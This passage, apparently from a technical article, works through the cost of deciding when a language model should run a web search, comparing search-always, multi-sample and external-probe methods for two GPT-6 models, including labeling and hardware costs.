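Take the OpenAI prices used earlier, with 100 tokens in each question and 200 in each answer, and suppose that every search adds 2,000 tokens of text to the input. With GPT-6.1 Sol, 1,000 unaided answers then cost $2.20, and 1,000 answers with one search each cost $16.20. Suppose also that both adaptive methods send 400 of the questions to the search engine, and that running the open-weight model for the external probe costs 5 cents:

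| Method | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Search for every question | $16.20 | $10.31 |
| Five samples each, then 400 searches | $17.48 | $4.67 |
| External probe, then 400 searches | $7.85 | $4.24 |

With Sol, the more expensive model, sampling costs more than searching for every question, and would save money only if it sent fewer than 32% of the questions to the search engine. With Luna, five samples cost 55 cents, so the choice between sampling and a probe can depend on which predicts errors better. If Sol wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning for each attempt, the five samples alone would cost over $250. Fifty follow-up questions are also expensive, at about $32 for Sol without reasoning, because each request repeats the original question and answer.

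The table leaves out some costs of the external probe. Labeling 1,000 training questions takes $2.20 for Sol's answers, and someone has to find questions with reliable reference answers. The 5-cent figure also applies only if the machine is busy all day. If the customer rents one for $1 an hour just to run the open-weight model, using the probe with Sol saves money only above roughly 2,900 questions a day. A service with fewer questions would do better with a classifier on the question's text, which can run on a server it already has.
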